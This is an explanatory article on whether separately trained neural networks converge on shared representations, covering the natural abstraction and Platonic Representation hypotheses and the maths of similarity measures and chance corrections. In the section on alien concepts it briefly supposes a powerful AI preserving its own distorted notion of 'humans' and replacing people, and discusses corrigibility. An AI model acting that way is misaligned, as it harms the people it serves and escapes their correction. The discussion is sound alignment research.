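# Representational convergence as a test of observer-independent abstractions

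## The claim that different learners find the same boundaries in the world

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to encode the same inputs in similar ways. A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, called weights. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have found that networks with different designs and training data often converge. In 2024, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that encodings grow more similar as networks improve, and that the similarity extends to pairs in which one network has processed only images and the other only text.

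Some researchers take this convergence as evidence about the world as well as about networks. If learners that began differently keep finding the same boundaries, such as the one between a dog and the ground it stands on, perhaps any capable learner would find them. Others expect machines to move away from human concepts as they become more powerful. The dispute matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because people state their goals in human concepts.

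### Representations, abstractions and boundaries

A computer stores a photograph of a dog on a leash as a grid of brightness values. A vision network passes the grid through a series of processing steps called layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list at a given layer is the network's representation, or embedding, of the photograph at that layer. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry, often hundreds or thousands in total. If the points for two photographs are close together, the network encodes the photographs as similar. A language model produces vectors from a sentence about a dog on a leash in the same way.

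Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems represent the same inputs as alike. Much of the literature calls this "alignment", which is unrelated to AI alignment. Scale means the size of a network and the amount and variety of its training data.

An abstraction is a summary of many details that keeps what is useful for predicting other things. A dog on a leash consists of more than 10²⁶ atoms, but someone who wants to know whether it will catch a squirrel needs only its position, its speed, the length of the leash and perhaps its temper. A boundary groups some things into one unit and leaves others out. The usual boundary around the dog includes the legs and tail but not the leash or the grass. This makes sense because the legs and tail go where the dog goes, while the leash comes off. A different boundary may be more useful to a cyclist trying to get past, who can treat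 the dog, leash and owner as a single obstacle.

An observer here is a system that learns from data through particular sensors and for particular goals. The cyclist is one, and so are animals and AI models. A boundary is observer-independent to the extent that observers with different sensors and goals would all find it.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gave the best-known statement of the idea that such boundaries are common. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

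- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that is relevant "far away" from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures (designs of mind) learn and use approximately the same summaries.

One of his examples is a gear. It contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but a single number, its angle of rotation, is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Another is a sled on a slope. Billions of variables, such as the phase of the moon, could in principle affect its speed, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

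Wentworth argues that such summaries belong to the physical system, not to whoever studies it. The argument is clearest for a gas, an example he repeats in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of his research. Molecules in a box collide constantly, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. No real observer knows the starting velocities exactly, so knowledge of individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. Only a few quantities that the collisions leave unchanged still help: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. He holds that the same is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. The argument does depend on one fact about observers, their limited precision, but every physical observer shares that limit.

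The choice of which system to summarise sets the boundaries. Wentworth's lecture slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, describe abstraction as summarising some chunk of the world, and add that people turn out to be able to choose chunks that have short summaries. On this view, "dog" is a good chunk because a few facts summarise it well, while "the dog's left half plus the nearest metre of grass" is a bad one.

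A dog is still a harder case than a gas, because no conserved quantity marks its boundary. Wentworth gives a different argument for kinds of living things in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. If only one tree existed, most of its genetic sequence would predict nothing elsewhere. Because many genetically similar trees exist, a learner can use what they have in common to make predictions in many places. The same would apply to dogs, though this supports "dog" as a category more directly than it supports the boundary of a particular dog.

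In the same discussion, Wentworth concedes that needs and surroundings affect which abstractions a mind uses. A prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island, for example, would have no use for "snow". He claims only that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. One person may lack the concept of snow, or divide it more finely than another, but two people will not have intuitive notions of snow that are extremely close and yet different. As support, he notes that people work out what a word means from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the candidate meanings formed a continuum. The hypothesis therefore allows a learner to lack a human concept, but a learner with many concepts that were close to human ones and yet different would be evidence against it.

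*Natural Abstractions*, a review of this research programme by Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's proposals for describing those abstractions mathematically (the later ones are called "natural latents"). The hypothesis could be true even if the mathematics needs replacing.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

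*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) draws on measurements of trained networks to propose that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper uses Z for events in the world, X for images of them and Y for text about them. The dog in the park belongs to Z, and the photograph and caption are two projections of it. A network trained on photographs and a network trained on text each build vectors from their own projection. According to the paper, both come closer to representing the probabilities of the underlying events as they grow and train on more varied data and tasks. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows on a wall.

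Two networks rarely have comparable vectors. The lists may differ in length, and the tenth entry in one has no particular relation to the tenth entry in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compare kernels. If f(x) is the vector for input x, the kernel is the table of values

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

where the brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The table records how similar each input is to each other input for one network. Two networks have similar representations when their tables are similar. To compare a vision model with a language model, the experimenters use pairs of pictures and captions, build one table from the pictures and one from the captions, and compare those.

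Huh and colleagues divide the Platonic Representation Hypothesis into two parts. The first is the "Anna Karenina scenario" that Bansal and colleagues described in 2021, in which all neural networks that perform well represent the world in the same way, just as all happy families are alike in the opening line of Tolstoy's novel. The second is that this common representation reflects a statistical model of the underlying reality. The second part is needed because successful networks could all be alike because they share a bias or a body of data, in which case their similarity would be little evidence about the world. Huh and colleagues also note a limit to their claim, which is that learners with different sensors may never reach identical representations, since touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour.

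The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns high-level summaries and the units they summarise, whereas the Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns the geometry of vectors. Two networks can have the same geometry even if their individual numbers stand for different things. Suppose a network encodes pictures with two numbers, one for the presence of a dog and one for the presence of a leash. A dog on a leash gets (1, 1), a dog alone (1, 0) and a leash alone (0, 1). A second network rotates these points by 45 degrees, to (0, 1.41), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Up to rounding, every inner product is the same in both networks, so their kernels match. Yet neither number in the second network stands for the dog. Adding the two numbers and dividing by 1.41 recovers the dog's presence, but whether later layers use the dog as a unit cannot be determined from the kernels alone.

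Conversely, two learners might both treat the dog as a unit but disagree about its neighbours, because one places dogs near wolves based on how they look and the other places them near leashes and vets based on what people write. Neither hypothesis implies the other, so evidence for one supports the other only with further argument.

### The expectation of alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long expected nearly the opposite. In point 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to think that advanced AI will be lethal, he writes that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thinks that even for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, what lies behind the numbers would very likely not translate into comprehensible human thinking, even if people could read it.

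Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considers this claim the main source of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. When he changes that one assumption in his own picture of the future, his other forecasts come close to Yudkowsky's, and a 99 per cent probability of doom seems reasonable to him. He gives about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on the point.

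He argues that this matters greatly for alignment. Suppose people want a powerful AI to keep dogs safe. The instruction works only if something inside the AI corresponds to "dog" and to "safe", and still does in situations nobody foresaw. If no faithful counterpart exists, or if it is too complex for any training method to pick out, the AI cannot reliably follow instructions. Even an AI that aimed to keep humans around would then be preserving its own version of "humans", and might replace people with something that fitted that version and needed fewer resources. If natural abstraction mostly works, these difficulties shrink. AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* adds that there would then be no fundamental barrier to reading a superintelligence's internal concepts, and that people might even be able to edit its goals.

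Yudkowsky's reply under Wentworth's post is much milder than point 33. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, and he expects some match with human concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world. He expects a worse match for concepts about possible actions, and the worst for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the observer's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", a category that an AI with nothing like effort may lack. He argues that human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. By that standard, an AI's concept of a dog's outline should match ours well, its concept of a leash (a thing for holding) less well, and its concept of "lovable" hardly at all. MIRI's text of May 2025 keeps the stronger wording, but the graded version is more useful because an experimenter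 can check whether the match worsens in that order.

Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* objected that human values influence what people do, so a system that predicts people well would need to represent those values, reflective or not. That seems right, but it gives no reason to expect the system to act on them. Yudkowsky guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether current training methods can direct an AI at any intended goal, even when a suitable concept is available. Wentworth doubts that they disagree about this, since he does not trust those methods to do it either. Shared concepts would remove one obstacle to alignment, but developers would still need a way to direct an AI at the intended goal.

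### From agreement to observer-independence

The argument from convergence starts from the premise that different observers represent the world in similar ways, and that the similarity increases as they improve. The best explanation, on this argument, is that the world has a structure that makes those representations useful. The conclusion is that any capable observer, including one far beyond human ability, would find the same boundaries. The argument is closely related to convergent realism, the view in philosophy of science that successive scientific theories get closer to the truth.

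The claim needs four premises, and the most contested is that the observers are independent. Agreement between two observers adds little evidence if both learned from the same source. Language models learn from text by people who already distinguish dogs from leashes, and vision models learn from photographs in which someone has pointed the camera at the dog. *An Ontology of Representations*, a critical essay from February 2026, makes this objection. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures to the training data broadens the sample, but people built all the instruments and chose what to record with them. The essay accepts that the convergence is real but denies that it shows structure independent of any mind.

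The similarity measure must also detect the right kind of sameness. Two systems can score well by chance or because of features of the measure itself, and the rotated encoding above shows that even a perfect score with neither problem can miss the sameness that matters here. This leads to a third premise, that the match must include boundaries. If two models both place the park photograph near other photographs of dogs on leashes, their representations match for whole scenes but may not match on where the dog ends.

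Finally, the trend must continue past human ability. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a reason to doubt this: a superintelligent AI will probably have options that no human could have imagined, and human concepts will be "an awkward fit at best" for them. He admits that nobody can give a direct example. Machines might also keep converging with one another but not with people. Wentworth's convergence claim would then hold, but his human-compatibility claim would fail.

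Even with good measurements, agreement counts as evidence only so far as the rival explanations make it less likely. In terms of probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(agreement | world's structure) ÷ P(agreement | rival explanation).

In a hypothetical case where the world's structure would produce the observed agreement with probability 0.9 and shared data would produce it with probability 0.8, observing the agreement raises the odds of the first explanation over the second by a factor of only 1.125. Most of the proposed explanations allow for rising similarity among models trained on photographs and text made by humans, so that finding alone does little to distinguish them.

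A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised a further rival by distinguishing a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that short summaries work well, from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis", that only one set of them does. The gear and the sled support the weaker claim. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island relative to the stars. Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, and the navigators had great difficulty understanding bird's-eye maps. People with the same kind of brain can thus navigate successfully with either system.

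The accounts part ways over the following observations.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | Learners with different sensors, data and designs share units such as "dog"; where they differ, one of them usually lacks the concept altogether; the match with human concepts lasts beyond human ability | Many concepts that nearly match human ones; capable machines that agree with each other and not with people |
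| Platonic representation | Similarity of whole geometries rises with scale and competence, across images and text too, as far as the sensors carry the same information | Similarity that stalls or falls while competence rises, though both learners have the same information |
| Human-scale data | High similarity among models trained on human photographs and text; much less among models whose data come from other physical scales or other instruments | Equally high similarity among learners whose data people neither selected nor shaped |
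| Useful but not unique abstractions | Several workable sets of concepts for the same surroundings, which vary with tasks and tools | One set of concepts among learners with very different tasks |
| Alien concepts, in Yudkowsky's graded version | A fair match for physical things, a worse one for concepts about action, the worst for values and other reflective concepts | In very capable systems, as good a match for reflective concepts as for physical objects |

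## Choosing a measure of similarity between representations

Researchers need a formula that turns two sets of vectors into one score to tell whether two models represent inputs in similar ways, and there are dozens of them. Two formulas can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, because each measures some differences between the representations and ignores others.

Comparing the vectors entry by entry does not work, because the order of the entries within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping the third and tenth entries of every vector, along with the weights that the next layer applies to them, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Training starts from random weights, so two networks that learned the same things would almost certainly have them in different orders.

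### Which differences to ignore

A measure ignores a difference if the score is the same with and without it. Most measures ignore reordering and rotation. It is harder to decide whether a measure should ignore stretching. In the earlier dog-and-leash encoding, the dog is (1, 0), the leash is (0, 1), and a dog on a leash is (1, 1), equally far from the other two. Multiplying the first number by ten puts the dog on a leash ten times closer to the dog alone than to the leash alone. But the next layer can undo the change by dividing one of its weights by ten, so the network can behave exactly as before.

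The same holds for any invertible linear map, meaning any reversible combination of rotations and stretches. But in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a measure should ignore rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, and not unequal stretching. First, they prove that with 1,000 photographs and vectors of 1,000 or more entries, some linear map can almost always carry one network's points exactly onto another's. A measure that ignores linear maps therefore gives every pair of networks the same score. Some image networks have layers that wide. Second, ignoring unequal stretching discards information. Networks trained by gradient descent, the usual procedure, learn first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks with different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions.

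The convergence argument concerns which things different learners treat as alike, so the distances between representations matter. Someone who only wants to know whether two models hold the same information might still choose a measure that ignores stretching.

### Five measures

In the formulas below, X is a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each vector entry. Y is the corresponding table for the second model. The experimenter first centres both tables by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. The size of a table, written ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

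Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' kernels, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Multiply the two kernels entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the kernels' sizes:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ ÷ (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other. A variant replaces the linear version's inner product with a function that falls off quickly with distance, so close pairs count for more. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the variant's scores depended more on the choice of images than the linear version's did, even though the variant used 30,000 images and the linear version 10,000.

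Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. For each system, list the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, then correlate the two lists:

RSA = correlation of dᴬ(i, j) with dᴮ(i, j) over all pairs i < j.

With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the sizes of the distances matter. With the Spearman correlation, only their order does.

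Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first model's entries and a weighted sum of the second's that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the inputs:

ρ₁ = max over w, v of correlation(Xw, Yv).

It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The score is the average of the ρ values or of their squares. Kornblith and colleagues show how this relates to CKA. A principal component is a direction in a model's space, and the components come in order of how much the points vary along them. Let uᵢ be the pattern of values across the inputs along the first model's i-th component and λᵢ its variance, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the second model. If p is the smaller number of columns, then

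CCA (mean square) = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² ÷ p,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² ÷ (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

CKA is CCA with each match between components weighted by their variance. A component with 1 per cent of the top component's variance in both models counts as much as the top component in CCA, but gets one ten-thousandth of its weight in CKA. SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) are compromises between the two. SVCCA drops the smallest components before applying CCA, while PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

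The orthogonal Procrustes distance asks how closely a rotation or reflection R can bring one set of points to the other. With both tables scaled to size 1,

d² = min over R of ‖XR − Y‖² = 2 − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …),

where the s values are the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how strongly the two models vary together along each matched pair of directions. A distance of 0 means that the two sets of points coincide after rotation. The top line of the CKA formula equals the sum of the squares of the same values. A shared direction with a tenth of the strength of the main one therefore contributes a tenth as much to Procrustes but only a hundredth as much to CKA.

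The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses the least information. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and count how many appear in both sets:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| ÷ k.

Huh and colleagues based their main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on this score, with k = 10 and about 1,000 inputs. They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict, since the exact similarity between unrelated things, "such as an orange and Bill Gates", may not matter. They also built a hybrid that applies CKA only to pairs that are near neighbours in both models, and the trend became clearer as they lowered k. Their argument is reasonable, but they made it after CKA gave a weak result, and the size of the reported convergence depends partly on the choice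 of measure.

The measures also differ in grain, which is how fine the distinctions are that a comparison can detect.

| Measure | What it ignores | Grain | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Coarse; high-variance directions dominate | To compare the overall layout of many inputs, with no extreme outliers |
| RSA, Pearson | The same, and a constant added to every distance | Coarse when the inputs form well-separated groups | To compare systems with no common coordinates, such as a model and a brain |
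| RSA, Spearman | Any change that keeps the order of the distances | Medium | When the two systems' distance scales are not comparable |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | All directions count equally, including noise | To ask whether two models hold the same linearly readable information, with far more inputs than vector entries |
| Procrustes | Rotation and reflection, and uniform scaling once the tables have equal size | Between CKA and CCA | When weaker directions should count, but noise should not dominate |
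| Mutual nearest neighbours | Any change that leaves each input's neighbours the same | Fine, and finer when k is a smaller share of the inputs | To ask which things two models treat as most alike |

### An example with two groups of three

Suppose models A and B each place six photographs, three of dogs and three of boats, on a line. B uses the same positions as A but swaps two dogs and two boats.

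| | Poodle | Beagle | Husky | Canoe | Ferry | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

In model A, the beagle is the nearest neighbour of both the poodle and the husky, and the poodle is the nearest neighbour of the beagle. In model B, the husky is the nearest neighbour of both the poodle and the beagle, and the poodle is the nearest neighbour of the husky. Every dog has a different nearest neighbour in the two models, and so does every boat. The mutual nearest-neighbour score at k = 1 is therefore 0, whereas two copies of model A would score 1.

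RSA with Pearson correlation hardly changes. In both models, the nine distances between a dog and a boat lie between 97 and 103, and the six within a group lie between 1 and 3. The Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances is 0.999, as is linear CKA. The Spearman correlation is only 0.73, because it uses ranks, which give the gap between 3 and 97 no more weight than the gap between 2 and 3.

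All of these scores are correct, because both models separate dogs from boats in the same way but differ completely in which dogs they place closest together. Raising k to 2 takes the neighbour score from 0 to 1, because each dog's two nearest neighbours are the other two dogs in both models. A score at one value of k therefore describes agreement at only one level of detail, which also depends on how many inputs are being compared.

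Conversely, a high neighbour score does not show that two models arrange the larger categories in the same way. Suppose we add a tight group of three trees, and model A places the dogs nearer the boats while model B places them nearer the trees. If neither model changes the order within any group, RSA falls but the neighbour score at k = 1 or 2 is perfect.

### Where the measures fail and disagree

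A single point can ruin a CKA score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take two identical copies of a representation and move part of one copy steadily further away. If only one point x moves, their theorem gives a limit of

CKA → 1/(n − 1) × (‖x‖² ÷ average ‖x‖²) × √D,

where D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ². For 10,001 inputs, a point of typical length and D = 100, CKA falls to 0.001, although 10,000 of the points have not moved. If the next layer gives no weight to the direction of the move, the network's outputs do not change either. Moving one whole class of inputs away from another has a similar effect, even if the same dividing line separates the two classes with the same margin.

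Davari and colleagues also adjusted trained networks to make CKA high or low without substantially changing what the networks did. They cite earlier work in which, without any such adjustment, a few dominant data points caused the high CKA between the later layers of large networks.

Measures that use only the order of distances are less sensitive to outliers. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), Soares, Gawade and colleagues disturbed 2 per cent of the points in two datasets, one of random points and one of 10,000 image representations. A reliable measure should stay close to 1 in this test. For order-based measures, they derive bounds that depend on the proportion of outliers but not on how far away they are.

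CKA can also miss changes that affect what a network can do. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, starting with the smallest. For each measure, they noted when the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models with different random starts. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to judge whether film reviews were positive. Its accuracy was 80 per cent before any components were deleted, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

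| Measure | Components deleted before the measure registers the loss | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA does best here but fails a second test. Two BERT models that differ only in their random initialization should have similar seventh layers, but under PWCCA those two layers are further apart than the seventh layer is from any other layer of its own network. CKA passes this test, and Procrustes passes only when the seventh layer is compared with layers at least four or five steps away.

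In a related check, Kornblith and colleagues took ten identically designed image networks and used each measure to match every layer in one network with its counterpart in another. CKA found the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time, and the CCA-based measures did so between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent of the time. All the measures did better than chance on transformers, the design behind current language models, so CCA does not always fail.

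*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison, with 24 measures and six tests on image, language and graph networks (graph networks process data about connections, such as citations). Two tests check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in their accuracy or answers. The other four use models or layers whose differences are known in advance. No measure was consistently best. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best for vision was Jaccard similarity, a close relative of the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

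One of the six tests is directly relevant to convergence. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial clues to the right answer to the training data and varied how reliable the clues were, so that some models learned to depend on them and others did not. They then scored how well each measure could be used to tell these models apart, with 1 as a perfect score. For one image network, CKA, RSA, Procrustes and Jaccard similarity all scored 1.00. For BERT on film reviews, none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64, and CKA scored 0.38. Two language models can thus rely on different features of their input without any standard measure clearly showing it.

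The measures agree on many broad comparisons. Huh and colleagues found that most measures ranked pairs of models in much the same order across 78 vision models. But those models ranged from strong ones to one with random weights, and such large differences are probably easy to detect. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of brain responses to scenes, reports that CKA and Pearson RSA results correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. CKA still gave relatively higher scores to a later visual region and lower ones to early vision, where the information is spread over many weak directions.

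A more basic problem is that the features with the most variance may not be the most important. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several features of their input at once. The networks represented simple features more strongly than complex ones. RSA and regression give most weight to strong signals, so they tend to neglect the complex features and can over- or underestimate how similar two systems are.

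In a follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on several tasks look very similar to networks trained only on the easy one. They take the similarity seriously because the easy features are real and affect behaviour, but they warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study whatever gives the strongest signal.

In the dispute over alien concepts, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to match people fairly well on physical things and badly on values. If physical categories account for most of the variance, an AI system and a person could differ in this way and still get a high similarity score. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence against his view. A better test would compare the two on inputs that differ only in the disputed concept.

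### Ordering the criteria for sameness

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues propose a way to organise these disagreements. They treat each measure, together with a passing mark and a procedure for applying it, as a criterion that a pair of models either meets or fails. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair that meets the first also meets the second. For exact agreement, the main criteria run from strongest to weakest as follows (Shi and colleagues use squared distances):

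1. All distances are equal.
2. All distances are equal after one rescaling, which gives a perfect CKA score.
3. All distances are equal after rescaling and adding a constant, which gives a perfect Pearson RSA score.
4. All distances come in the same order, which gives a perfect Spearman RSA score.
5. Around each input, the other inputs come in the same order of distance.
6. Each input has the same k nearest neighbours.

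Other criteria don't fit into this sequence. One compares minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that join all the inputs with the least total length. It is weaker than the fourth criterion, but it neither implies the sixth nor follows from it. Together, the criteria form a lattice, which means that any two have a weakest criterion that implies both and a strongest one that both imply.

On this account, a claim that two models "share" a representation is incomplete until it names a criterion. A full description of what they share includes every criterion they meet. Meeting a stronger criterion implies meeting the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Shi and colleagues point out that the idealised Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims agreement on all distances, the strongest criterion, while the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, one of the weakest. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026),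 in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, accept the evidence about neighbours and limit the claim to it.

Meeting a strong criterion guarantees meeting the weaker ones only for exact agreement, which real models never reach. Once a researcher allows some tolerance, a pair of representations can meet a loose version of a strong criterion and fail a strict version of a weak one. In the dogs and boats example, the two representations have a CKA of 0.999 but no shared nearest neighbours. Researchers who claim that representations are shared therefore have to state the tolerance as well as the measure.

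Vision and language models disagree about which pairs of inputs are closer together, at least in the 136 vision–language pairs that Shi and colleagues tested. If the models agreed on the order of all distances and differed only in how they stretch the scale, the fourth criterion would hold and CKA would understate their agreement. To test this, Shi and colleagues first fitted the best rescaling plus constant, and then allowed any stretch that keeps the order. The extra freedom typically explained only another 0.04 to 0.12 per cent of the discrepancy.

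Disagreement on a strong criterion may be weak evidence about the world. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The second half of the network can undo any invertible linear map applied by the first half, so the task does not fix the distances between representations. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs came within the tolerance on CKA or on neighbours, however large the training sample. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs reliably agreed on both measures from about 4,000 examples. Given that much data, pairs trained under either procedure reliably agreed on a weaker criterion that ignores stretching. The networks had therefore found the same structure in the data under both procedures, but CKA showed it only with weight decay.

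Two models can agree on all distances without using the same units, as the rotated dog-and-leash encoding shows. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between translation, where one model's representations can be mapped onto another's, and concept consistency, where the individual concepts match one to one. In their experiments, training systems to achieve one did not reliably produce the other.

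## Correcting similarity scores for chance, model width and depth

Two unrelated representations can still get a high similarity score, and on some measures the score rises with model size. This matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because its main evidence is that similarity rises as models improve, and better models are usually larger. The computer scientist Maria Brbić says in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from the Swiss technology institute EPFL, that her group began by asking why two random, untrained models would score above zero.

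Part of the answer is width, the number of entries in a model's vectors. Another part is depth, the number of layers.

### The effect of width

Suppose two models give each of n inputs a vector of d random numbers, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Such vectors are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction. The two models' vectors are unrelated, so an ideal similarity score would be 0.

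Each diagonal entry of the kernels K and L compares an input with itself. It is a sum of d squares, so it is close to d. Every other entry is a sum of d products of unrelated numbers, so it has mean 0 and variance d.

In the top line of the CKA formula, the n diagonal entries contribute about d² each. The other products are negative as often as positive, so they nearly cancel, and the total is about nd². In the bottom line, the square of each kernel's size is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from everything else. Therefore

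CKA ≈ nd² ÷ (nd² + n²d) = d ÷ (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models have a CKA score of about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. The whole score comes from the diagonals of the kernel matrices, where CKA compares each input with itself. In very wide random models, each input is similar to itself and almost equally dissimilar to every other input, so the kernels match even though the models are unrelated.

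Real representations are not isotropic, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for any two representations. If an experimenter pairs the inputs at random, the average CKA is

√(D_A × D_B) ÷ (n − 1),

where D is the effective number of dimensions defined earlier. Two models with 4,096 entries per vector but only 50 effective dimensions would have a chance score of about 0.05 instead of 0.8. Width still matters in practice. In two families of image models, Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a correlation of 0.88 between the combined width of two models and the score that the pair had to exceed to beat chance. They also prove that width inflates CKA when two models do share something. With a fixed number of inputs, the score in their example approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the real similarity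 is.

The nearest-neighbour score has a much lower chance level. If two models are unrelated, the second model's k neighbours of an input are effectively a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs. Each neighbour has a k ÷ (n − 1) probability of also being among the first model's neighbours, so the expected score is k ÷ (n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 0.01 at any width. The chance level of RSA also stays near zero, because RSA leaves out the diagonal.

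Neuroscientists met the problem earlier because brain recordings often have many more measurements per input than inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared two image networks with recordings from people who looked at photographs, then shuffled the recordings so that each photograph had the response to a different one. Shuffling did not change the CKA scores for magnetic recordings and lowered them only slightly for brain scans. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, gave zero for the shuffled data and a small positive score for the correctly ordered scans. But according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the usual debiased formula can give very low scores to perfectly matched representations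 when researchers record only a sample of the inputs and neurons.

### The effect of depth

A 24-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 768 pairs of layers. Nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, so Huh and colleagues, like many others, scored every pair and reported the highest result. But the highest of many chance scores is greater than their average, and it tends to increase with the number of scores. If chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, then for M pairs of layers

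expected highest score ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant. The second term grows slowly. Going from 2 layers in each model to 128 raises M from 4 to 16,384 but multiplies the term by only 2.6. Neighbouring layers in a real model are also similar to each other, so a search over 768 pairs offers fewer than 768 independent chances of a high score.

Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the two effects add up. The project page of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives an example with 128 inputs, where width alone produces a CKA of 0.67 between two unrelated models and the search over layers raises it to 0.83.

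### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure called null calibration, which estimates the chance level from the models themselves. For one pair of layers, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the similarity score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Leave the first model's vectors in place and shuffle the second's, so that the photograph of a dog may end up with a caption about a bridge. Calculate the score again.
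3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times.
4. Sort all the scores, including s, and take the one 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold c.
5. Rescale the original score:

calibrated score = (s − c) ÷ (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c.

Shuffling destroys the match between the two models' inputs but does not change the geometry within either model. The shuffled scores therefore include the similarity that arises by chance from the models' widths and effective dimensions. Suppose one pair of models has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while a larger pair has a CKA of 0.84 and a threshold of 0.80. Both have a calibrated score of 0.2, so the larger pair's higher CKA was due to chance.

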